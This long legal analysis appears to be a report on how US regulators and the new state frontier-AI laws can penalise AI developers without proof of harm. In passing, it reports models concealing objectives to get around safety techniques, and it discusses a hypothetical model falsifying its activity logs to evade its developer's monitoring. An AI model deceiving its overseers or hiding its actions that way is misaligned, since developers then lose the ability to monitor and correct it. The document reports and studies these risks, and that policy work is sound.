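The FTC charged Rytr with giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that sold falsely labelled woollens. The retailers knew the labels were false, but the Court still held the manufacturer responsible because it had given them the means to deceive shoppers. The FTC also charged Rytr with unfairness, arguing that the review tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews, which would lead people to buy bad products and take sales away from honest businesses.

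The agency based its case on likely harm, which it inferred from Rytr's design and volume of use. It did not identify any Rytr-generated review that someone had posted.

Rytr settled without paying anything. According to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the order would bar it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. The order would not affect Rytr's other templates. The commissioners voted 3-2 on party lines, the only split vote in the sweep, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

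Consumer groups thought the inference was sound. Truth in Advertising's *In the Matter of Rytr LLC* (2024) argues that people bought the tool because it fabricated reviews. Ordinary shoppers have no financial reason to pay for help with an honest review, and Rytr's marketing seemed aimed at companies and marketers. Consumer Reports (2024) compared the case to data security, where the FTC has brought nearly a hundred actions since 2005 against companies that failed to anticipate misuse by others. It stressed that this is not strict liability, because a company only has to take precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent.

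Consumer Reports also cited Qchex, a website that let anyone create cheques on any bank account number without adequately checking that they controlled the account. The FTC sued and won. The case is a good precedent for requiring companies to guard against foreseeable fraud by their customers, but the FTC had much better evidence there, because Qchex had created about 150,000 cheques on accounts that it later froze for fraud.

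### Rytr: the dissents and the reversal

Two commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the theory would also apply to the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since someone could use any of them to write a false review. He accepted that the FTC can act against products whose only real use is deception. For a product with both honest and dishonest uses, he thought the FTC must show that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to deceive. He cited a case in which a clockmaker licensed its famous name to another company and did nothing when it learned that the company was using the name to mislead buyers.

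Ferguson also had objections that did not depend on this reading of the law. He thought it too early for the FTC to regulate generative AI aggressively, and he worried about free speech, because the product helps people write.

Holyoak (2024) addressed unfairness in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, arguing that the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews and ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. A dog owner who reads the invented line about shedding might remember that their own dog's shedding had worsened, and edit the draft to say so. Holyoak wrote that unfairness "requires proof—not speculation—of harm". Taken literally, that is stricter than the statute, which also covers conduct likely to cause harm. She is more persuasive on the narrower point that if so many fake reviews were reaching shoppers, the FTC should have been able to find one.

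The pencil comparison is less persuasive, because nobody sells pencils specifically for writing testimonials. Ferguson said he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how many of the drafts people posted as reviews of things they had never tried, which neither side had established. The numbers for replica handbags are very hard to explain innocently. They are weaker evidence of misuse by subscribers who generated a handful of drafts, and the ban took the tool away from those people too.

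The order became final in December 2024. A year later Ferguson was chairman, Holyoak had left, and the FTC had only two members. On 22 December 2025 both voted to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and had nearly always modified the order instead of cancelling it.

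The legal reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follow the dissents. The FTC wrote that it can use the means-and-instrumentalities theory in at least three situations:

- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material;
- the product is inherently deceptive;
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

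It found that the complaint matched none of them. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated thousands of reviews, but the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew anyone was publishing them. On unfairness, it found that the complaint lacked facts showing that injury was likely and did not show that any harm outweighed the tool's benefits.

The policy reasons for the Rytr decision came from the White House. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American AI. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy describes the Rytr decision as the first FTC action to carry out that instruction. The commissioners wrote that the Rytr order burdened a young industry.

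These policy reasons explain why the FTC reopened the case, but they depended on the legal ones. The commissioners called the burden undue because, in their view, Rytr had broken no law. They did not claim that they could excuse a real violation to encourage innovation, and they cited the DoNotPay order as the kind of enforcement they would continue. Their legal reasoning would also apply to a tool without AI. But no court has ruled on either the FTC's 2024 view or its later one, so a future commission could return to the 2024 view.

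Hogan Lovells concluded that the FTC will now require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power. The agency may well choose its cases that way, since the head of its consumer protection bureau said it was targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm". But the legal test has not changed, and the commissioners themselves applied the "likely to cause" wording. A policy statement would not change the test either. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter to the FTC about an AI policy statement the president had ordered it to issue, noted that a 2019 executive order required agencies to treat such guidance as non-binding.

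A 2024 rule still lets the FTC pursue businesses that post fake reviews, and the agency sent warning letters under that rule to ten companies on the day of the reversal. But it has given up an order against a company whose tool made fake reviews easy to produce. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) calls the reversal "a green light for scammers", which is too strong because the rule still applies to them.

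### Why a proven violation may cost nothing

A company can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act and owe no money. For decades the FTC avoided this problem by suing in federal court under Section 13(b), which lets it seek injunctions, and persuading judges to also order repayment. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

The case concerned payday lending companies controlled by Scott Tucker, which had misled borrowers about what their loans would cost. They made more than five million loans and took about $1.3 billion in deceptive charges. A lower court ordered Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b), which the FTC had relied on, authorised only an injunction and not refunds. The justices did not question that the lending was deceptive, and the borrowers had plainly lost money.

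The FTC can still get money for consumers under section 19, but the process is slower. It must usually win a final administrative order first, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the company broke an FTC rule, the agency can go straight to court. In both cases the money has to redress an injury to consumers, so the FTC must show a loss to get refunds, even though it can prove deception without showing one.

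Civil penalties don't depend on loss and can exceed $50,000 per violation. For a first offence, though, the FTC generally must show that the company knowingly broke a specific rule, which is one reason the agency writes such rules. Search Engine Land noted that the rule on fake reviews strengthened enforcement after *AMG*. The FTC has no comparable rule on AI safety testing, so a developer that lied about a test, fought the case and lost might pay nothing for a first offence.

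### What the states can do

Hogan Lovells expected more enforcement to move to the states as the FTC's priorities changed. State consumer laws often resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, and some give government lawyers much stronger remedies.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the ban covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can sue under it over violations of other laws. "Fraudulent" is broader than ordinary fraud and covers anything likely to deceive the public. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can ask for an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. They do not have to show that anyone was injured, or even that anyone believed a false statement. In setting the penalty, the judge considers factors such as how serious and persistent the misconduct was and the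 defendant's net worth.

Small penalties add up when a company repeats a misleading statement many times. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. The courts counted 241,630 violations at $1,250 each, based on how often the company had circulated misleading material. Many patients said the implants had injured them, but the state did not have to prove any injury to collect the penalties.

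Until 2004, private plaintiffs could also sue under the law on behalf of the public, even without an injury of their own. Some lawyers used this to extract settlements from small businesses over technical violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who were injured and lost money or property because of the practice. They can recover what they lost and ask for an injunction, but they cannot claim damages or penalties. Because this requirement is in the state statute, it applies even though California's courts do not follow the federal rules on standing.

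The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that buyers who would not otherwise have bought them had lost money. By the same reasoning, a subscriber who chose an AI model because of a false safety claim could sue for the subscription price. Someone who used the free version would have a much harder time suing, because they paid nothing.

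### Florida's suit against OpenAI

A state that can win without proving harm may still allege it. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on public nuisance, which lets a state act against conditions that endanger the community.

Part of Florida's case against OpenAI is an ordinary deception claim, which the state could try to prove without naming an injured person. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable and safe for teenagers, and that the advertisements did not disclose that the chatbot makes mistakes. It contrasts Altman's description of one model as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" with invented court cases and bad tax advice.

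But Florida also describes several deaths. It cites Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and Sam Nelson, a teenager in Texas who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom with Xanax. It also cites the shooting at Florida State University, where the gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT how to operate his weapon minutes before he killed two people.

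These allegations help the state in ways that misleading advertisements alone would not. Florida closely follows the federal unfairness test and claims that consumers suffer substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. The state points to people who have already died, which avoids the weakness in the Rytr complaint, where the FTC could not show that a single fake review had reached a shopper. Evidence of serious harm may also persuade a judge to order changes to the product, not just to the advertising.

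The disadvantage is that OpenAI can now dispute causation, as it does in the private suits. It can also cite the Rytr reversal, because ChatGPT has many legitimate uses and Florida courts must give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. Florida would answer that OpenAI knew about the dangers and kept promoting the product as safe. If the state cannot prove that ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths, its unfairness and nuisance claims will be much weaker, but it could still win on the advertisements. Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

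## What can a securities regulator punish without investor losses?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company for making a false claim to investors without showing that anyone lost money. Investors who sue for damages must prove that they lost money and that the deception caused the loss. The SEC can also penalize a listed company for poor records or weak internal procedures, even if nobody made a false statement.

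### What investors must prove and the SEC need not

The main ban on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements and misleading half-truths connected with buying or selling securities. Investors and the SEC can both sue under it. The SEC can also sue under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which applies to people who obtain money through a false statement when selling securities. Most courts don't let private investors sue under that section.

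| | Investor, Rule 10b-5 | SEC, Rule 10b-5 | SEC, section 17(a)(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material falsehood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | Intent or recklessness | Carelessness |
| Reliance | Yes, but often presumed | No | No |
| Economic loss | Yes | No | No |
| Loss causation | Yes | No | No |

A false statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that when a statement concerns an event that may never happen, courts should weigh both how probable the event is and how much it would matter to the company. A false statement about an unlikely disaster can therefore be material if the disaster would ruin the company.

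Investors and the SEC face the same test for intent, but investors have a harder time meeting it. Their complaint must contain facts that strongly suggest the defendant meant to deceive or was reckless, and they usually have to write it before they can demand internal documents. The SEC can subpoena those documents during its investigation.

Reliance means the investor bought or sold because of the false statement. Few shareholders read company filings, so *Basic* lets courts presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market. The theory is that the market price reflects the company's public statements, so anyone who buys at that price relies on them indirectly.

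The last two rows of the table come from *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005). Investors alleged that Dura, a drug company, had misled them about the prospects of an asthma spray. The shares lost almost half their value in a day when Dura warned of poor drug sales. Months later Dura announced that regulators would not approve the spray, and the price dipped but recovered within about a week. The investors argued that they lost money as soon as they bought at an inflated price. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a buyer who overpays could at that moment resell the share at the same inflated price.

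Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share that would have cost $90 if the truth had been public. If the investor sells for $100 while the deception lasts, the investor loses nothing. If the truth comes out and the price falls to $90, the investor loses $10. If a chip shortage hits in the same week and the price falls to $70, the investor has to show how much of the $30 drop came from the deception.

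In the example of the developer that skipped its biological weapons test, investors would have no fraud claim during the year when nobody discovered the truth, but the SEC could sue as soon as it found out.

### Taking the profit when nobody lost

The SEC also seeks to recover what the wrongdoer gained, a remedy called disgorgement, and appeals courts used to disagree about whether this required investor losses. The investment adviser Navellier had misled clients about a strategy's track record and argued that the clients had profited, but in 2024 the First Circuit upheld an order to disgorge more than $22 million. In *SEC v. Govil* (2023), the Second Circuit had held that a court cannot order disgorgement on behalf of investors who lost no money. That rule applied in New York, the country's financial centre.

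The U.S. Supreme Court resolved the split in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Ongkaruck Sripetch had run schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, whose shares trade at very low prices. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the defendants acquired shares, funded promotions that did not reveal who was paying for them, and sold when the price rose. Sripetch accepted a judgment against him, but when the SEC asked for over $4.1 million, he objected that it had no evidence that investors had lost anything.

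Justice Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, began by distinguishing damages, which courts measure by the victim's loss, from disgorgement, which they measure by the wrongdoer's gain. Disgorgement comes from equity, a body of law that developed to provide remedies when ordinary damages were inadequate. Courts of equity had long ordered people to hand over profits without proof of loss. In a 1936 Kentucky case, a man ran tours of a cave that lay partly under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property and had lost nothing, but the court awarded him a third of the profits.

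Sripetch argued that disgorgement is supposed to restore the status quo, and that paying people who lost nothing would go beyond that. Gorsuch replied that when a wrongdoer gains and nobody loses, a court must either take the gain away or let the wrongdoer keep it, and that courts of equity traditionally take it away.

An AI developer might make a false safety claim and then raise $10 billion by selling shares that would have sold for $9.8 billion if investors had known the truth. The SEC could argue that the extra $200 million came from the deception and seek that amount, even if the shares had since doubled in price and no buyer had lost money.

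The SEC still has to respect the limits in *Liu v. SEC* (2020), where the Supreme Court held that disgorgement cannot exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and that courts must award it for victims. Before *Liu*, the SEC had often sent the money to the Treasury. The Court left open whether the SEC can obtain disgorgement when returning the money to investors is not feasible. Congress wrote disgorgement into the securities statute in 2021, and the SEC now argues that the new provision frees it from having to connect the money to particular victims. The Court declined to decide whether it does in *Sripetch*.

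Disgorgement for a pure process violation is also uncertain. Under the equitable rule, the wrongdoer must have interfered with someone's legally protected interests, and Sripetch did not dispute that he had. Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case* advises defence lawyers to contest this point when the only charge is poor record-keeping or selling unregistered securities. The objection seems sensible, because it is much harder to identify whose rights are interfered with by poor record-keeping than by a lie to a buyer.

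Justice Thomas agreed with the result but wrote separately that Congress had turned disgorgement into a legal remedy, which would entitle defendants to a jury. Appeals courts already disagree about the jury question. Thomas also noted that the SEC obtained orders for $6.1 billion of disgorgement in 2024 and returned only $345 million to victims. The SEC answered that it had collected less than the full amount and that it earmarks for distribution 88% of what it collects. Cadigan and colleagues report $10.8 billion in disgorgement and interest orders for fiscal year 2025, much of it from one long-running case.

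### False claims about AI

The SEC has used these powers against "AI washing", which means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI. Its first two cases, in March 2024, were against small investment advisers. Delphia claimed that its AI used clients' personal data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" (quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel). The SEC found that Delphia had not used the data this way. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found these claims false and misleading too.

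The SEC charged both firms under the Investment Advisers Act, which bans advisers from misleading clients, even through carelessness. Carrier Management (2024) reported a total of $400,000, of which Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC also found that both firms lacked proper compliance procedures. This was itself a process violation, because advisers must have written policies designed to prevent violations.

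In January 2025, the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto said the system eliminated the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that most orders still needed human help, and that many early units ran on another company's speech technology, which Presto had not disclosed. It charged Presto with making misleading statements and lacking adequate procedures for checking its disclosures. Presto had cooperated and was in financial trouble, and the SEC imposed no penalty beyond an order not to break the same rules again.

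In August 2026 the SEC settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that had promoted a marketplace for AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company and its founder raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors. They projected revenue as high as $250 million by 2024 and claimed up to 25 partnerships and a waitlist of customers. The SEC alleged that the marketplace was never commercially viable, the partnerships were not enforceable, and there was no real waitlist.

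This case was more about an AI company's business than about what its technology could do. The SEC charged only negligence, under section 17(a)(2), so it did not have to show that the founder, Archil Cheishvili, meant to deceive anyone. Without admitting the allegations, he agreed to pay $50,000 in disgorgement, about $9,000 in interest and a $50,000 penalty, subject to court approval. The total is about 2% of what the investors put in. Penalties this small may not deter a company that hopes to raise billions.

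All four companies had made specific claims that the SEC could compare with what they were doing. Making that comparison is much easier than assessing whether a model is safe. The SEC can check a developer's claim that it ran a particular safety test in the same way, but it has little to check if the developer says only that its models are "responsible".

### Bad records and weak controls

Listed companies also have duties they can break without deceiving anyone. Congress created two in 1977, after investigators found that hundreds of American companies had made questionable payments, including bribes to foreign officials, and that many had disguised the payments in their accounts.

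The first duty is to keep books that accurately reflect the company's transactions in reasonable detail. A company that records a $50,000 bribe as a consulting fee breaks this rule, even if the amount is far too small to matter to investors. The second duty is to maintain internal accounting controls, such as procedures that give reasonable assurance that managers have authorised each payment. In a 1983 case against a coin dealer, World-Wide Coin Investments, a federal judge held that the SEC did not have to prove intent to establish a breach of either duty.

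The SEC added the third duty in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. Companies must maintain disclosure controls, procedures for getting important information to the executives who decide what to tell investors. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, a title insurer, almost $500,000 for breaking this rule, but did not charge it with lying. A flaw in the company's software had exposed more than 800 million images of documents, some with Social Security numbers. The security staff had found the flaw months earlier, but the executives who approved the company's public statements about it did not know that.

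The SEC went further in 2023, when the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle charges that included lacking an adequate system to collect complaints of workplace misconduct and assess whether investors needed to know about them. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she saw no limit to this reasoning.

An AI developer could have the same problem if its safety team found a dangerous capability and nobody told the people drafting the annual report. But First American and Activision both settled, so no court tested the SEC's interpretation in those cases. A court did test it in *SEC v. SolarWinds*.

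### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Russian government hackers hid malicious code in its updates, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them before the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging fraud and weak accounting and disclosure controls.

The accounting controls charge depended on the word "assets". Under the 1977 law, a company's controls must ensure that people have access to its assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC argued that source code and databases were among SolarWinds' most valuable assets, so poor passwords and badly managed access broke the law. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected this argument because the rest of the provision concerns transactions and financial statements. He thought the SEC's reading would also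 let it regulate padlocks on storage sheds and safety measures at water parks.

The judge dismissed the disclosure controls charge for a different reason. SolarWinds had a system for grading security incidents and reporting serious ones to executives. The SEC complained that staff had graded two incidents too low, but the judge held that a company can make mistakes without having a deficient system.

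The fraud charge survived in part. SolarWinds had posted a "Security Statement" on its website saying the company had strong password rules and careful access controls. The SEC alleged that employees knew this was untrue. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it too, and the judge held that it could support a securities fraud claim.

No jury considered that claim. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025 and cannot sue again over the same allegations. SolarWinds paid nothing. The SEC said the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Judge Engelmayer's ruling does not bind other courts, but it is detailed, and a developer accused of poor safety controls would cite it.

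The decision makes it hard to treat a skipped biological weapons test as an accounting violation, since the test is unrelated to authorising payments or preparing accounts. The disclosure controls rule fits better, but the SEC would need evidence that the developer had no working system for reporting such lapses. One engineer forgetting to tell the right person would probably not be enough. The SEC's strongest case would be over the false claim on the developer's website, which is similar to SolarWinds' Security Statement.

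### Penalties and juries

Harm still affects how much a company pays. The statute sets three levels of civil penalty, with maximums for a company ranging from roughly $118,000 to about $1.2 million per violation. The highest level applies only when the violation involved fraud or deliberate or reckless rule-breaking and also caused substantial losses or created a significant risk of them. This is close to a likely-harm standard, but it affects the size of the penalty, not whether the company broke the law. A court can instead set a penalty up to the amount the defendant gained.

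The SEC used to impose many penalties through in-house judges. In one such case, it accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors and ordered him and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury trial. The majority reasoned that courts of law, which used juries, had traditionally imposed penalties meant to punish, and that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud.

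The SEC therefore has to go to federal court to get a penalty in a contested fraud case. It can still settle without a trial, as it did with GenesisAI. *Jarkesy* did not change what the SEC has to prove, but a trial is slower and more expensive, and jurors may be reluctant to punish a company that hurt nobody.

*Jarkesy* is less clear about process violations. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let a federal agency impose penalties for breaches of workplace safety rules without a jury. The *Jarkesy* majority left that decision in place, reasoning that the safety rules were new technical standards with no common-law equivalent. A penalty for weak disclosure controls looks more like the one in *Atlas Roofing*, and so would a federal penalty for skipping a required AI test. But the majority put so much weight on the punitive purpose of a penalty that a defendant would have a serious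 argument for a jury against either penalty.

### What can this law reach in an AI developer?

More AI developers are becoming subject to these rules. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed in June 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). OpenAI says it has filed confidentially for an IPO, its first step towards selling shares to the public (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Anthropic priced its offering on 18 November at $83 a share, with trading due to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The company itself was selling about 956 million shares, worth roughly $79 billion before fees.

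The ban on fraud already applied to these companies when they sold shares privately. Going public adds the duties on records and controls, and gives buyers in the offering a stronger claim of their own. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, they can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before a public sale. They don't have to show that the company was careless, or usually that they relied on the falsehood. Damages depend on a fall in the shares' value, so a buyer whose shares have only risen would recover nothing. If the price has fallen, the company can reduce what it owes by proving that something else caused the fall.

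Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discusses safety at length. Its cover states that the company's structure is consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". It also explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. A company that presents itself to investors this way would find it difficult to argue later that investors did not care about safety.

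The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

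Warnings like these partly protect the company, because investors cannot easily complain about a risk it described. They protect it less if the thing they warn about has already happened. Alphabet discovered a flaw that had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, Google+, but its next quarterly reports told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer that warned its safeguards "could fail" when it knew they already had would face the same argument.

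Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz compares the filing with how dangerous he believes AI to be, while Nolan compares it with ordinary share offerings. Even if Mowshowitz is right, a cautious tone is hard to challenge in court. An honest opinion does not become a false statement of fact because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis.

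Published safety policies give the SEC something more definite to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, covers when the company will publish risk reports and how it will select outside reviewers. If a listed developer falsely claimed to have followed such a policy, the SEC could cite the SolarWinds ruling to argue that a document on a company website can mislead investors.

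The SEC would still have to show that the falsehood mattered to investors, and most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it and do $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion for shareholders and $100 billion for the victims, but only the shareholders' loss counts towards materiality. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) makes the related complaint that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus.

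Securities law also does not require a developer to reduce any of these risks. The SEC does not assess whether a company's products are safe, and the cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that the agency has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. If the developer that skipped its biological weapons test had told investors so before selling them shares, its share price might have fallen, but the SEC would have had no fraud case over the missing test, and the developer could still have released the model.

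## What do American frontier AI laws punish?

State lawmakers have tried to fill the gap left by securities law with laws for frontier AI developers. The bill California's legislature passed in 2024 reserved fines on developers mostly for violations that caused harm or imminent danger, but the state's current law punishes a violation even if it causes neither.

### SB 1047 and the retreat to harm

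State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by the California Legislature, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, build a way to shut the model down, test it before release and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

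Earlier versions of the bill let the state seek large penalties for breaking these rules even if nobody had been hurt. In a July letter to the Assembly, Anthropic (2024) objected to this "pre-harm enforcement", arguing that AI safety was too new for the state to know which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company wanted developers to write their own protocols and to share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol contributed to it.

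Anthropic wanted the state to be able to act before harm occurred if a company failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Most of these grounds for action later appeared in SB 53.

Wiener amended the bill in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for a group campaigning for the bill, explained that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

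Under this version, a developer that skipped its biological weapons test would have broken the law, but the attorney general could not have fined it unless the release caused harm or created an imminent danger. An auditor who recklessly broke the audit rules could have owed up to $50,000 even if no harm resulted.

The attorney general could still have asked for an injunction before anyone was hurt, but Calvin noted that California courts grant one only if the conduct threatens irreparable injury. In a second letter that August, Anthropic (2024) accepted that this power was much narrower than the original enforcement power but still called it "a vector for overreach". A critic writing in Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047* made the opposite complaint, that lobbying had effectively erased the bill's enforcement. That is an overstatement, since the penalties after an accident were heavy,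 but a careless developer who caused no accident would probably have paid nothing.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and did not account for whether a system was used in a risky setting. He accepted the need to act early, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less.

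### Four ways to break SB 53

Wiener's next bill became law. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer owes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it:

- fails to publish a required document, or to send one to the state;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it is following its framework;
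- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

The Act does not specify how to count violations. If a developer releases one model without running three tests it promised, the state could argue for three violations and the developer for one.

SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers, although some of the law's duties apply to smaller ones too. A start-up with less than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a sufficiently powerful model must publish a basic report about it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it doesn't, the attorney general might instead use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries much smaller penalties.

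Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, but safety employees can sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting a violation or a serious danger. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This protection matters for enforcement because a skipped test has no victim to complain about it, and the employees who were supposed to run the test are the people most likely to know it was skipped.

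Amendments weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report.

### Harm comes back in the incident reports

Under SB 53, a developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

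| Incident | Is injury required? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes, harm from that risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but catastrophic risk must rise materially |

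A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If thieves stole the weights of a model that could help them make a biological weapon, SB 1047 would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours, because its reporting rule covered theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 does not require a report under its theft category until someone dies or is injured, by which time a warning is much less useful.

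SB 1047 required early reports of danger but limited most fines on developers to cases of harm or imminent danger, whereas SB 53 allows fines without harm but mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, a cyberattack by AI agents, like the one California alleges against OpenAI over Hugging Face, would probably count as a critical safety incident only if it involved an injury, a catastrophe or deception of the developer.

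The deception category is narrow. If a model in everyday use inside the company falsified its activity logs to hide its actions from the developer's monitoring, the developer would have to report it only if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The same behaviour would not count if the model deceived a customer instead of the developer. Much depends on what "materially" means, which the developer will usually be the first to decide.

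The developer is penalized for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. If its model causes a death and the developer reports it on time, the developer has complied with the reporting duty. It might still have violated its framework, for example by not installing a safeguard it had promised.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted close copies of SB 53, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much tougher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes penalties in the original version of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments cut the penalties by 90% and brought the Act close to SB 53.

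The three laws now compare as follows for large frontier developers:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Publish required documents, follow own framework, report incidents, make no false safety statements | Same | Same, plus a yearly independent audit; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Trigger for a penalty | Breaking one of these duties | Same | Same |
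| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

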